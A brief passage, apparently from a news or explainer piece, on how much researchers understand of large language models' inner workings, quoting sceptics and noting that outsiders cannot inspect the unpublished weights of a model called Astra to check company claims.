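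Sceptics think researchers have much further to go. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' inner workings. Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Hilton's figure doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's 90%, because someone can know what most of a model's parts do and still understand very little of what they do together.

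These neuron studies used models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI doesn't publish Astra's weights. Outsiders who want to know whether Astra has general intelligence can study its behaviour and read what the company reports about its internals, but they can't check that report by inspecting the model themselves.
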